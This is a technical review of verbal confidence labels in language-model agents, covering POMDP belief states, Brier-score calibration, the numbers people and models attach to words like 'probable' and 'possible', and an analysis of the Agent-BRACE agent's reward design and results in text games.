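# Verbal confidence labels in language-model agents: calibration, and when underconfidence is better than overconfidence

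## Belief states, confidence labels and how calibration is measured

A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model acts step by step, in a game, a web browser or a software project, and reads the result of each action before choosing the next. The agent usually sees only part of its surroundings and must infer the rest, a condition called partial observability. Some agents list their inferences and mark each one with a confidence label, such as "confirmed", "probable" or "unknown". An agent is well calibrated if its labels match how often the labelled claims turn out to be true. It is underconfident if the claims are true more often than the labels imply, and overconfident if they are true less often. Underconfidence is commonly considered the safer error, because an unsure agent keeps looking for evidence instead of committing to a conclusion. This report examines when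 that is true.

Suppose an agent in a text game has to find a chest. It has walked through the kitchen and the hallway but not the bedroom, and it writes that the chest is "probably" in the bedroom. Take "probably" to mean about 75 per cent. If the claims it labels "probably" come true 90 per cent of the time, the label is too weak, and the agent may waste moves searching the kitchen again. If they come true 40 per cent of the time, the label is too strong, and the agent may use up its only key on the bedroom door and find an empty room.

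### The belief state

The standard mathematical model of this situation is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) introduces it with the example of an office robot that sometimes overshoots its turns and mistakes a corridor for a corner. The model has six parts: the set S of states the world could be in; the set A of actions open to the agent; the transition function T, where T(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′; the reward function R, which gives the reward for taking an action in a state; the set Ω of observations the agent could make; and the observation function O, where O(s′, a, o) is the probability of observing o after action a leads to state s′. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action.

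Kaelbling and colleagues split the agent in two. A state estimator keeps the belief state, written b, which assigns a probability to every state. A policy chooses the next action from b. After each action and observation the estimator computes a new belief from the old one by Bayes' rule:

b′(s′) = O(s′, a, o) × Σₛ T(s, a, s′) b(s) ÷ Pr(o | a, b)

The sum gives the probability of each new state after the action, based on the old belief. Multiplying by O gives more weight to states in which the observation was likely, and the division makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

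Their example has four squares in a row. The third is the goal, and the other three look identical. A move east or west succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise goes the opposite way, and a move into a wall leaves the agent where it was. The agent starts with probability 1/3 on each of squares 1, 2 and 4, moves east, and does not see the goal. Square 2 gets 0.9 × 1/3 = 0.3, from a successful move out of square 1. Square 4 also gets 0.3, from a move into the eastern wall. Square 1 gets 0.067, from failed moves out of squares 1 and 2. Dividing each by the total, 0.667, gives 0.1 for square 1 and 0.45 each for squares 2 and 4. If the agent moves east again and still does not see the goal, the probabilities for squares 1, 2 and 4 become 0.1, 0.164 and 0.736.

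The belief after the first move shows why the agent needs more than a single best guess. Squares 2 and 4 are equally likely, but the agent should go east from square 2 and west from square 4. Even after the second move, an agent that stored only "square 4" would lose track of the one-in-four chance that it is somewhere else, and in a larger building that chance might affect whether the agent should stop and read a sign. Kaelbling and colleagues call the full distribution a sufficient statistic. Once the agent has computed it properly, no further fact about past actions or observations would improve its knowledge of the present state or raise the reward it can expect, so it can discard the history.

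*Towards a Belief-Based World Model for LLM Agents* (Kumar, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models benefit from access to such a belief. The researchers built beliefs by hand for several text games and let the model query them with questions such as "where is the egg?" Every possible container started with equal probability. When the agent found one empty, its probability dropped to zero and the others rose so that the total stayed at one. In two of the games, the model did consistently better with the belief than with a plain memory, which recorded what the agent had seen and listed anything else as not yet observed. The researchers then changed one game so that objects were more likely to be in some containers than others, and gave the model the possible places either with their probabilities or in random order without them. Both versions solved about as many tasks by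 the end, but the agent with probabilities solved them in fewer moves. The researchers took the starting probabilities from the rules of the games, so the beliefs were accurate by construction, and the results don't show how incorrect probabilities would affect an agent.

### Three ways of keeping track

An exact belief state requires a list of all the states the world could be in and a model of how they change. For small problems, a programmer can supply both. *Belief-State Engine* (Chattopadhayay and Halder, 2026) does this, using a separate program to compute the probabilities and pass them to the language model. This is rarely possible for open-ended text. *Agent-BRACE* (Singh, Khan and colleagues, 2026), which presents an agent that labels its beliefs, describes three substitutes.

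The simplest way to represent an agent's belief state is to keep the full history of actions and observations in the text the model reads. This loses no information, but the text grows with each step, and the model has to work out again each time what the history implies. Chattopadhayay and Halder also note that two histories can support exactly the same belief but differ in order or wording, and a language model may act differently on each.

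Another option is a running summary in prose. *ABBEL* (Lidayan, Bjorner and colleagues, 2025) tested this on five tasks, including the word-guessing game Wordle and the code-breaking game Mastermind. At each step the model rewrote its summary and then chose an action from the summary alone. The summaries were mostly compact, averaging 21 per cent of the length of the full history by step 20 for DeepSeek V3 and 52 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. But success often fell compared with the same model reading its full history, by up to 58 per cent for DeepSeek R1 and up to 17 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Lidayan and colleagues found that the summaries had missing facts, bad inferences (for instance, that a secret code could not repeat a digit) and invented memories of earlier moves, all of which passed into later summaries.

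A summary can express uncertainty, for example by saying that the code may contain a 7. Another criticism from Singh and colleagues, that summaries reduce the whole distribution to one best guess, therefore seems too strong as a general rule. The failures Lidayan and colleagues describe are also lost or false facts more than lost doubts. But a model can leave the hedge out of its summary, and then readers can't tell that it was unsure.

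In a list of labelled claims, each entry states one fact and carries one word from a fixed scale, so the agent cannot write "the chest is in the bedroom" without indicating how sure it is. The list only approximates a belief state, because labels on separate claims do not have to be consistent with each other in the way that probabilities over complete states of the world do. For example, an agent can write that the chest is probably in the bedroom and also that it is probably in the cellar. If "probably" means 75 per cent, these add up to more than 100 per cent, which is impossible for a single chest.

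### Scoring a label

Checking a confidence label requires two numbers. The nominal probability, c, is the probability the word conventionally stands for, say 0.75 for "probable". The truth rate, t, is the share of claims with that label that turn out to be true. Calibration means that c and t agree for each label. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, define calibration more generally to mean that a fraction p of all predictions made with confidence p are correct.

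The usual summary score comes from weather forecasting. Brier (1950) proposed it in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, aiming for a score that would not tempt forecasters to state something other than what they thought. The modern version is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the claim is true, 0 if false), averaged over all claims. Lower scores are better. Brier added the squares for both rain and no rain, so his scores run from 0 to 2 and are twice the modern ones.

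For a single label the expected score takes one line of algebra. A fraction t of the claims are true, and each contributes (1 − c)². The remaining 1 − t are false, and each contributes c². So the average is

t(1 − c)² + (1 − t)c² = c² − 2ct + t = (c − t)² + t(1 − t)

*External Correspondence* (Yates, 1982) gives the same expression for a forecaster who announces the same probability every time. The first term measures miscalibration and is zero when c = t. The second term remains even when the label is perfectly calibrated, and is largest, at 0.25, when half the claims are true.

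In the chest example, the agent's word stands for c = 0.75 and the truth rate is t = 0.90, so the expected Brier score is 0.15² + 0.90 × 0.10 = 0.0225 + 0.09 = 0.1125. A word that stood for 0.90 would have scored 0.09. If the truth rate were 0.60 instead, the original word would be too strong by the same margin. The second term would rise to 0.24, but the miscalibration term would still be 0.0225, because squaring removes the sign. The Brier score therefore penalizes a label that is 15 points too low as much as one that is 15 points too high. If one of these errors is safer, the reason must be how the agent uses its beliefs.

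The second term also makes raw scores hard to compare. Yates imagines two diagnosticians, one scoring 0.13 and the other 0.23, where lower is better. The disease rate was 10 per cent among the first one's patients and 45 per cent among the second one's. Forecasting those rates for every patient would have scored 0.09 and 0.2475, so the first diagnostician did worse than this baseline and the second did slightly better. Similarly, an agent's score may fall during a game just because later claims are easier.

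Calibration also differs from the ability to tell true claims from false ones. Suppose two agents judge the same 100 claims, of which 70 are true. Agent A gives every claim 0.70. It is perfectly calibrated, but its labels give no reason to look in one room before another. Agent B gives every true claim 0.80 and every false one 0.40. It is poorly calibrated, because its 0.80 claims are always true and its 0.40 claims are always false, but ranking claims by its labels would put every true claim above every false one. B also has a better Brier score, 0.076 against A's 0.21. The AUROC, a standard measure of this ability to rank claims, is the chance that a randomly chosen true claim has higher confidence than a randomly chosen false one, with ties counting half. It is 0.5 for A and 1 for B. Brier warned that a good match between forecast and observed frequencies does not show how useful the forecasts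 are, and Yates thought that researchers paid too much attention to calibration and too little to more important qualities.

### Two meanings of "underconfident"

Singh and colleagues call a model underconfident when its truth rates consistently exceed its nominal probabilities (t > c). "Underconfident" can also mean that the stated probability is too close to even odds, so the side it favours is right more often than the label implies. For example, a claim rated 0.25 favours "false" with a confidence of 0.75, so the label is underconfident in this second sense if such claims are false more than 75% of the time.

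| Nominal probability | Truth rate | By truth rate against nominal probability | By distance from even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.90 | underconfident | underconfident |
| 0.75 | 0.60 | overconfident | overconfident |
| 0.25 | 0.40 | underconfident | overconfident |
| 0.25 | 0.10 | overconfident | underconfident |

The two meanings always agree above 0.5 and always conflict below it, because giving "the chest is in the bedroom" a probability of 0.02 also means giving "the chest is not in the bedroom" 0.98. If claims rated 0.02 are true 60 per cent of the time, the agent is underconfident in the first sense, but it has given 0.98 to negations that are true only 40 per cent of the time. This is overconfident disbelief, and it will lead the agent to skip the bedroom when looking for the chest.

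In psychology, *The Trouble With Overconfidence* (Moore and Healy, 2008) distinguishes overestimating one's performance from being too sure that one's beliefs are accurate. Moore and Healy point out that the most popular kind of experiment cannot separate the two. It typically asks people to choose between two answers and rate their confidence in the choice from 50 to 100 per cent. *Calibration*, an article on medical risk prediction, similarly distinguishes predicted risks that are generally too high or too low from those that are too extreme or not extreme enough.

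The second meaning is the relevant one for an argument about hedging, because hedging means staying near even odds. The subjects in Yates's forecasting study also hedged, tending to answer 0.5 when they felt they knew little about an event, but how much they felt they knew was barely related to how good their forecasts were.

### The claim under test

Singh and colleagues state the common view that, in sequential decisions under partial observability, "underconfidence is a safer failure mode than overconfidence". They argue that a hedging agent will keep exploring and gathering evidence, while an overconfident one may commit to a false picture of the world and act on it irreversibly. The argument assumes that hedging leads to more checking and that commitment is hard to undo.

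The first is about the policy. An underconfident label leads to a check only if the policy uses the label and a useful check is available. It can also send the agent to the wrong place. If the label understates the chance that the object is in the bedroom, the agent may search the kitchen cupboards again and learn nothing new. Checking and committing are also not always distinct. Kaelbling and colleagues stress that in a POMDP every action can both change the world and yield information, as walking into the bedroom does.

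How hard a commitment is to undo depends on the environment. Kumar and colleagues give the example of a car about to change lanes without knowing what is in its blind spot, where a glance takes almost no effort and a wrong move could cause a crash. Opening the wrong cupboard in a text game uses up only one move, but moves are limited. Lidayan and colleagues saw models correct a false belief once an observation contradicted it, sometimes too late to make up the wasted turns. Long searches can also use up the available moves. In one of the household games that Kumar and colleagues used, an agent without access to the belief used all its moves searching the fridge, shelves, drawers and even the stove burners for an egg that was in the garbage can.

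## What numbers words such as "probable" and "possible" stand for

Scoring a label requires a nominal probability, and the examples so far took "probable" to mean 75 per cent. Sherman Kent's *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964), an essay on how CIA analysts worded their judgements, uses the same figure. Kent wanted a fixed scale because of an embarrassment in March 1951. An official estimate had called an attack on Yugoslavia that year "a serious possibility", and a few days later the chairman of the State Department's policy planning staff asked Kent what odds the phrase meant. Kent had meant 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, but the chairman and his staff had assumed much lower odds. Kent then asked the colleagues who had approved the sentence with him, and their answers ranged from 20 to 80 per cent.

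Kent and a colleague, Max Foster, first chose 11 phrases and attached a number to each. They gave this up, because the evidence seldom justified such fine distinctions and the precision would be lost on readers anyway. On the second try they began with the numbers and kept five steps:

| Phrase | Probability | Give or take |
|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 93% | 6 points |
| Probable | 75% | 12 points |
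| Chances about even | 50% | 10 points |
| Probably not | 30% | 10 points |
| Almost certainly not | 7% | 5 points |

Kent deliberately gave "possible" no number. He reserved it for events that are neither certain nor impossible and whose odds the analyst cannot estimate, but he admitted that people also use it for low odds, below 40, 30 or 20 per cent. An agent's label "unknown" is similarly ambiguous. If it means that the agent cannot estimate the odds, it has no nominal probability, and scoring it as 0.5 wrongly treats it as a forecast of even odds.

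Kent's scale never became a rule. Some of his colleagues, whom he called the "poets", thought it gave language a bogus precision. A CIA survey, Wark's *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, found general agreement on "probable" and some of its equivalents, but much disagreement about other terms.

### How people and models read the words

*Quantifying Probabilistic Expressions* (Mosteller and Youtz, 1990) collects the average numbers that respondents gave for 52 expressions across 20 studies. The respondents were mainly students, medical workers and science writers. For most expressions, the averages differed only modestly between studies, but "possible" was an exception because it meant distinctly different things to different people.

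Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, used these averages as a human benchmark for 19 language models, from small open ones such as Llama3-8B to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5. They chose 11 expressions between "impossible" and "certain" and wrote three prompts. In the first, the model had to give a whole number from 0 to 100 for an expression. In the second, it also had to give a short explanation. In the third, it had to turn a number into a word or short phrase and then, in a separate query, turn that phrase back into a number.

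On the first prompt, the models' averages put the expressions in the same order as people's, and the values for "impossible", "even chance" and "certain" were almost the same as people's. The largest gap was for "possible", which averaged about 51 for the models and 37 for people. The models also differed from one another more on this word than on any other. Some people put "possible" near zero and others near 50, so hardly anyone may use it to mean 37.

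Apart from the three fixed points, the models tended to give higher numbers than people did, both for negative words such as "unlikely" and for positive ones such as "likely". The shift was about 2 points larger for the negative words, but Petridis and colleagues treat that difference as only suggestive. Because the models' numbers are generally higher, an agent will look more overconfident when its truth rate is compared with them than with people's numbers.

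Asking for an explanation made most models' answers more consistent but did not remove the upward shift. It also led to some strange errors. In one trial, GPT-OSS-20B gave "almost certain" a probability of 1 per cent because it had estimated how likely the text of the prompt was to occur in ordinary writing. Several of the stronger models became less consistent about "possible" when they had to explain their answers, perhaps because they interpreted the word differently each time.

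Rewording a claim as its negation can also change the probability it implies. "The chest is unlikely to be in the bedroom" and "the chest is likely to be somewhere else" should imply the same probability, but the human averages for "likely" and "unlikely" add up to 85 instead of 100, so the two sentences differ by 15 points. The models' averages add up to about 96, which reduces the difference to about 4 points.

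The third prompt tested each model's consistency. Petridis and colleagues drew 30 numbers at random, ran each one through both steps five times, and measured how far the returned number was from the original. A model that answered 50 every time would be off by 25 points on average. Some error is unavoidable because a model uses a limited number of phrases. If it returns k evenly spaced values, each value covers a stretch of 100/k points, and the average distance from the middle of that stretch is a quarter of its length, or 25/k. GPT-5.5 returned 15 different values, so its minimum error was 1.7, and its actual error was 4.5. Llama3-8B (27.7), Mistral-7B, Qwen-14B and GPT-5.4 nano all did worse than a constant answer of 50. People seem to do the task well. In *Quantitative Meanings of Verbal Probability Expressions*, Reagan, Mosteller and Youtz also asked in both directions and found the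 answers highly consistent.

All these prompts presented the words in isolation, and the numbers can change when the words appear in a sentence. Belem, Kelly and colleagues (2024), in *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans*, tested whether ten models could identify how sure someone else was of a statement. Seven turned the expressions into numbers much as people do, but whether the statement was true affected their numbers more than it affected people's. A model that reads an agent's notes and converts "probably" into a number may therefore let its own estimate of whether the claim is true influence that number.

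How closely a model's numbers match people's also depends on the model and the survey. Tang, Shen and Kejriwal (2024), in *An Evaluation of Estimative Uncertainty in Large Language Models*, compared GPT-4 with a survey of 123 people and found significant differences for 12 of 17 expressions. The medians for "likely" were 15 points apart.

### One truth rate, opposite verdicts

Suppose an agent labels many claims "possible" and 45 per cent of them turn out to be true. If "possible" stands for 0.51, the models' average, the agent is overconfident by 6 points. If it stands for 0.37, the human benchmark, the same agent is underconfident by 8 points on the same claims, in the sense that they are true more often than the label implies.

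Other sources give different numbers for what people mean by these words. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, pooled several surveys into a table of 115 expressions, which puts "possible" at 0.464. If "possible" means 0.464, the agent is almost perfectly calibrated. Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, took their numbers from a 2022 meta-analysis of 35 expressions.

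| Number for "possible" | Truth rate minus nominal probability | By truth rate against nominal probability | By distance from even odds | Miscalibration term of the Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.51 | −0.06 | overconfident | overconfident | 0.0036 |
| 0.464 | −0.014 | slightly overconfident | slightly underconfident | 0.0002 |
| 0.37 | +0.08 | underconfident | overconfident | 0.0064 |

If confidence is measured as distance from even odds, the agent is also overconfident at 0.37, because the label implies that 63 per cent of the claims are false, but only 55 per cent are.

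More data would make the truth rate more precise, but it would not settle the choice between 0.37 and 0.51. With 100 independent claims, the standard error of the truth rate is about 5 points, so a gap of 6 points could easily be chance. With 2,500 claims, the standard error is 1 point. The choice between 0.37 and 0.51 is a convention that researchers have to fix before they can call an agent underconfident or overconfident, and Singh and colleagues did so for the labels in Agent-BRACE. This choice is most likely to reverse the verdict for "possible", since people and models agree much better about most other words.

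### Whether a marker keeps its accuracy

One way to avoid this problem is to ignore a word's usual meaning and measure how often a model is right when it uses the word. "Perhaps" could then stand for 90 per cent, provided the model used it consistently.

Liu, Zong and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence Estimation*, tested seven models on seven sets of questions, on subjects including mathematics, medicine and law. The models had to add one expression of confidence (an "epistemic marker") to each answer. The researchers calculated how accurate the answers with each marker were, then took that accuracy as the probability the marker stood for on new questions. The average calibration error was 8.2 points when the new questions came from the same set. It rose to 17.7 points when they came from a different set, slightly worse than the 16.6 points when the models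 stated their confidence as a number.

This seems to happen because a marker's accuracy mostly rises and falls with the model's accuracy on the whole question set (average correlation 0.76). A word that goes with mostly correct answers on easy questions can therefore go with many wrong ones on hard questions.

Even the order of the markers changed. The rank correlation between question sets, which is 1 if the order is identical and 0 if there is no relation, averaged only 0.21. The average was still 0.21 when Liu and colleagues excluded markers with fewer than 100 uses, for which accuracy estimates are rougher. If agents behave the same way, truth rates from one game are a doubtful guide to what the labels mean in another.

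The measured numbers can also be far from ordinary usage. Duan and colleagues fitted a number to each marker to best predict whether GPT-4o's answers to a set of science exam questions were correct. "Almost certain" was 0.68 and "very likely" was 0.36, compared with 0.92 and 0.85 in their table of human values. The individual values are somewhat suspect, because the study used only 300 training questions from each dataset and the value for "likely" was exactly 0, which would mean that every answer with that word was wrong.

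A marker that doesn't reliably indicate whether a statement is true might still indicate how sure the model is. Liu and Cohan (2026) tested this with 13 models and 11 question sets in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*. For each question, they sampled more answers from the same model and defined its internal confidence as the share that did not contradict its original statement. By this measure, a model that gives the same wrong answer every time is fully confident. They then assigned each marker the average internal confidence of the sentences that contained it.

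These numbers also transferred poorly to other question sets. Averaged over the 13 models, the error was about 0.12 on new questions from the same set and 0.20 on questions from a different one. The increase varied a good deal between models. GPT-5's error rose from 0.11 to 0.26, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 0.08 to 0.12.

Many models apparently separate hedged from unhedged statements more reliably than they separate one hedge from another. When Liu and Cohan counted the absence of a hedge as a marker, the order of the markers was fairly stable, with a rank correlation of at least 0.68 for 11 of the 13 models. When they left that marker out, the correlation fell from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B and from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, although it held at 0.78 for the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B. In an agent's list of beliefs, the step from "confirmed" to any weaker label might therefore carry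 more information than the step from "probable" to "possible".

### Replacing one phrase with another

*Calibrating Expressions of Certainty* (Wang, Lam and colleagues, 2024) represents each phrase as a distribution instead of a single number. The researchers argue that one person uses a phrase for a range of probabilities, and that different people mean different ranges. "Maybe", for example, could be the beta distribution with parameters 2 and 2, a symmetrical hump over the scale from 0 to 1. Its average is 0.5, but only 57 per cent of its weight lies between 0.3 and 0.7. To measure calibration, the researchers divide the scale into 100 intervals and spread each claim over them according to the distribution for its phrase. They then compare the weighted share of true claims in each interval with the probabilities that the interval covers.

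They correct miscalibration by changing the words. For every pair of phrases, they calculate how much replacing one with the other would raise or lower the calibration error. They then use optimal transport, which finds the most efficient way to turn one distribution into another, to determine how much of each phrase to replace. Under the resulting map, 30 per cent of the uses of "Likely" might become "Maybe". A penalty keeps the overall mix of phrases close to the original, because without it the map might improve calibration by giving nearly every claim the same middling phrase.

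Wang and colleagues tried this on 2,662 pairs of radiology reports, treating the CT report as the truth and the chest X-ray report as the prediction. The radiologists were generally underconfident with weak phrases such as "Possibly" and overconfident with strong ones such as "Likely". "Underconfident" here means that claims were true more often than the phrase's nominal probability. If confidence is instead measured by distance from even odds, weak phrases that stand for less than even odds are overconfident. For edema, the map's suggested replacement for both "Present" and "Likely" was "May".

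For language models, the researchers learned the map on half of each question set and tested it on the other half. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the map reduced the calibration errors of GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro from 0.22–0.28 to 0.04–0.10. On the science questions, it reduced Gemini's error from 0.17 to 0.06 but slightly worsened the calibration of the other two, which was already good. Methods that adjust the numbers behind the words, such as isotonic regression, can do about as well, but they leave the misleading word in the text.

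A relabelling map takes only a claim's label as input, so if it changes 30 per cent of the uses of "Likely", it selects them at random. The new labels may match the truth rates better, but they do not help an agent tell which of its beliefs need checking.

Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, also object that replacing single words ignores context and other hedges in the same statement. In their method, three language models rate how confident a whole answer sounds. The researchers fit a beta distribution to the ratings and adjust its average, using a correction learned from answers known to be right or wrong. Another model then rewrites the answer with suitable hedges.

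They also tested the correction on other kinds of questions. A correction learned on MMLU, a broad collection of exam questions, reduced calibration error by 38 per cent on other MMLU questions but by only 12 per cent on TruthfulQA. Every transfer between their three question sets brought some improvement. Yeh and colleagues note that transfer depends on the models erring in the same direction on both sets. If an agent hedged too much in one environment and too little in another, a correction learned in the first would make its labels worse in the second.

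## Agent-BRACE: an agent that writes down its beliefs with confidence labels

Singh and colleagues published Agent-BRACE in May 2026. The agent plays text games using two language models. The belief model keeps a list of claims with confidence labels, and the policy chooses the actions. The researchers built one version from Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and another from Qwen3-4B-Instruct. These open models have about 3 and 4 billion parameters, which is very small by current standards, so the results may not carry over to larger models.

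### From observation to action

At each step, the belief model receives the goal, its previous list and the new observation, and writes an updated list. Each line states one fact and must contain exactly one of seven labels. The prompt defines the labels by the kind of evidence behind a claim:

| Label | When the belief model should use it |
|---|---|
| confirmed (or certain) | The agent observed it this turn |
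| almost certain | The agent observed it earlier, and nothing has contradicted it since |
| probable | It follows from the goal or from a strong pattern |
| possible | The agent has not been there yet but has some reason to believe it |
| unlikely | The agent has visited nearby rooms and found no support for it |
| doubtful | Some evidence contradicts it |
| unknown | There is no evidence |

The list must cover the agent's location, the known exits, the objects relevant to the goal, the agent's inventory and its progress. It must not contain plans or advice, because the policy chooses the actions. The policy reads the list and the latest observation but not the history, so it loses any earlier fact that the belief model leaves out.

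In one of the paper's cooking games, the agent stands in a pantry with an empty shelf and a closed door to the south. The belief model marks the south exit "possible" and the location of the cookbook "unknown". The policy opens the door. After the next observation, the belief model changes the south exit to "confirmed", adds that the door is confirmed open, and leaves the cookbook "unknown". The policy then goes south.

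Singh and colleagues present this as an example of correctly expressed uncertainty. That is true of the door but not of the shelf, which both lists label only "probable" even though the agent has just seen it. Both lists also describe the shelf as empty and then, on the next line, mark whether it contains anything as "unknown". The prompt's definitions require stronger labels than these. The weak labels did no harm here because the agent left anyway, but with another policy it might have used a move to examine the shelf.

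In a second example, the agent opens a patio door. The belief model records the door as confirmed open but still marks the exit through it "possible". Despite this hedge, the policy walks through on its next move, which is also the quickest way to find out what is on the other side.

Separate labels also don't show how facts depend on each other. *LAMB* (Ding, Li and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this and presents an agent that stores its beliefs as numerical vectors instead of text.

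The paper's example is a mug that is either in the cabinet or in the sink. If each claim has a probability of 0.5 and the two are treated as independent, there is a 25 per cent chance that the mug is in both places and a 25 per cent chance that it is in neither. A policy that is given "possibly in the cabinet" and "possibly in the sink" must infer that the mug is in the sink if the cabinet is empty.

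### How training rewards a belief

The belief model first learns by imitation. Singh and colleagues had GPT-5.4 mini write belief lists in the required style and trained the belief model to reproduce them. The belief model and the policy then learn together by reinforcement learning: they play games, and after each batch the training algorithm makes outputs that earned high rewards more likely. The policy earns 1 for winning a game and 0 for losing it. The belief model earns a reward for every list it writes:

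R = F × (T + C + D + S) ÷ 4

F stands for format. It multiplies everything else, so a list that breaks the structural rules earns nothing, however accurate it is.

T, for state tracking, measures whether the list has kept up with the latest observation. A judge model, which is a separate language model that assesses the claims (here Qwen3-30B-A3B), makes the counts for this formula:

T = new ÷ (new + missing) × (1 − stale ÷ total)

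"New" is the number of newly revealed facts the list includes, and "missing" is the number it omits or gets wrong. "Stale" is the number of old claims the belief model left unchanged even though the observation contradicts them, and "total" is the number of claims on the list. In the pantry, the new fact is that the door is open. The second list includes it, so T is 1. If one of its seven claims had still described the door as closed, T would have been 6/7, or about 0.86.

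C measures state correctness by comparing the claims with the true state of the game, which the agent cannot see. A true claim with a suitable label gets full credit, a true claim with a badly unsuitable label gets half, and a false claim gets none. C is the average credit over all claims the judge can verify.

D, for diversity, is the entropy of the labels. It is 0 if every claim has the same label and 1 if the claims are spread evenly over all seven. S, for discounted success, rewards beliefs that help the policy win. It is γᵗ if the agent goes on to win and 0 if it loses, where t is the step number and γ is a discount factor.

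This reward does not directly measure calibration. A false claim receives no correctness credit whether its label is "confirmed" or "doubtful", so the belief model can't raise C by hedging a claim that may be false, though it can by leaving the claim out. D also rewards the model for using some weak labels, even if every claim on the list is plainly true.

Suppose the agent can see ten facts and labels them all "confirmed". C is 1 and D is 0, for a total of 1. Suppose the belief model instead spreads the same ten claims as evenly as possible over the seven labels, with only two still "confirmed". Even if the judge gives the other eight only half credit, C is 0.6 and D is about 0.97, for a total of 1.57. If T and S stay the same, the mislabelled list scores higher. This may help explain why Singh and colleagues found the labels underconfident, meaning that claims were true more often than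 the labels implied. The ablations, which remove parts of the system one at a time, compare success rates and not truth rates, so they do not test this explanation.

Sin, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs*, also object that the judge compares claims with the truth instead of with the evidence. If an object is equally likely to be under either of two cups, a claim that it is under the right one earns credit even though it was a guess. Agent-BRACE's prompt includes an instruction to mark down a "certain" claim when the evidence supports only "probable", but it provides the judge with only the claims and the true state, not the agent's past observations.

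Sin and colleagues tested a similar reward on three vision-language models in games where the agent gathers evidence and then gives an answer. A single model read the full history and wrote both the labelled claims and the action, and a judge scored the claims. Training raised accuracy by an average of 7.9 points. But the trained agents still gave 56 to 83 per cent of their answers before they had enough evidence, compared with 76 to 87 per cent without training.

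The researchers' own method scores each action against the exact probabilities, which the game's simulator can calculate from what the agent has seen. It raised accuracy by 17.1 points and reduced the share of premature answers to 44–46 per cent. When the researchers instead rewarded one of the models only for its stated belief, its accuracy did not improve on the kinds of games it had trained on and fell on the others. Rewarding accurate beliefs therefore does not necessarily teach an agent when to stop looking. Agent-BRACE's policy is rewarded separately for winning, but this also rewards lucky guesses.

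### Results

Singh and colleagues tested the system on three kinds of games made with TextWorld, a generator of text adventures. In Quest, the agent moves through rooms, opens doors and containers, and fetches an object. In Treasure, it searches a maze for a named object. In Cooking, it finds a recipe, gathers the ingredients, and prepares and eats the meal. The agent trained only on Quest games with two to four rooms. The test set had 200 games of each kind, and its Quest games had six to eight rooms.

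Agent-BRACE won an average of 72.8 per cent of the games with the smaller model and 79.3 per cent with the larger one. Singh and colleagues report improvements over the baselines of 14.5 and 5.3 points respectively. With the larger model, the strongest baseline was Direct-Action, a policy trained by reinforcement learning that reads the full history, which averaged 74.0 per cent. The other baselines in the table are ReAct, which writes out its reasoning before acting, and PABU, which keeps a summary of its progress. The larger model's figures are averages over three runs.

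| Method | Quest (%) | Treasure (%) | Cooking (%) | Steps on Cooking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 61.5 | 66.0 | 69.0 | 33.9 |
| ReAct, untrained | 61.0 | 69.5 | 13.2 | 24.4 |
| ReAct, trained | 75.5 | 74.0 | 13.0 | 40.6 |
| PABU | 83.0 | 70.7 | 32.5 | 72.1 |
| Direct-Action, trained | 74.0 | 72.5 | 76.0 | 31.5 |
| Agent-BRACE | 88.0 | 81.0 | 68.7 | 44.7 |

MEM1, which compresses its history into a running summary, averaged 45.0 per cent. Agent-BRACE also kept the policy's input nearly constant in length, while the input to methods that read the full history grew with every step.

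Agent-BRACE's advantage came from Quest and Treasure. In the main results for Cooking, Direct-Action won 75.5 per cent of games and Agent-BRACE won 69.0 per cent. The untrained model did about as well as Agent-BRACE and needed about 11 fewer steps. Cooking has a different structure from the training games, so the belief model may have learned to record what matters in Quest rather than in Cooking. With the smaller model, though, Agent-BRACE beat Direct-Action on Cooking by 7 points.

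The researchers also tested the larger model on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks such as heating an object and putting it away. Agent-BRACE solved 30.7 per cent of the tasks, compared with 27.9 per cent for Direct-Action and 24.3 per cent for the untrained model. One of the standard test sets has 140 tasks, and these percentages match 43, 39 and 34 solved out of 140, so the lead over Direct-Action may have been only four tasks. Agent-BRACE also took about twice as many steps as Direct-Action (39.1 against 19.1).

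Other agents do far better than Agent-BRACE on ALFWorld. The agent in *TSBPO* (2026) solved 136 of 140 tasks in familiar settings and 127 of 134 in unfamiliar ones. In a comparison by Ding and colleagues, Agent-BRACE solved 30.5 per cent of 200 tasks, PABU 86.5 per cent, and Gemini 3 Flash, with no special training, 97.5 per cent. PABU was also well ahead of Agent-BRACE on ScienceWorld, a set of simulated science experiments, with 61.5 per cent against 28, although Agent-BRACE did better on TextWorld. Ding and colleagues do not explain how they set up Agent-BRACE, which may account for some of the gap.

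### What the ablations show about the labels

The ablations show how much each part of the system contributes to its success rate. A dash means Singh and colleagues tested the variant only with the larger model.

| Variant | Smaller model, average (%) | Larger model, average (%) | Larger model, Quest / Treasure / Cooking (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 72.8 | 79.3 | 88.0 / 81.0 / 69.0 |
| Two labels instead of seven | 68.3 | 65.3 | 79.0 / 69.0 / 48.0 |
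| No tracking or correctness reward | – | 75.3 | 72.0 / 72.0 / 82.0 |
| Success reward only | 71.3 | 60.8 | 59.5 / 64.5 / 58.5 |
| No imitation stage, generic prompt | – | 69.3 | 79.0 / 74.0 / 55.0 |
| Frozen belief model | 51.3 | 56.7 | 77.5 / 57.0 / 35.5 |
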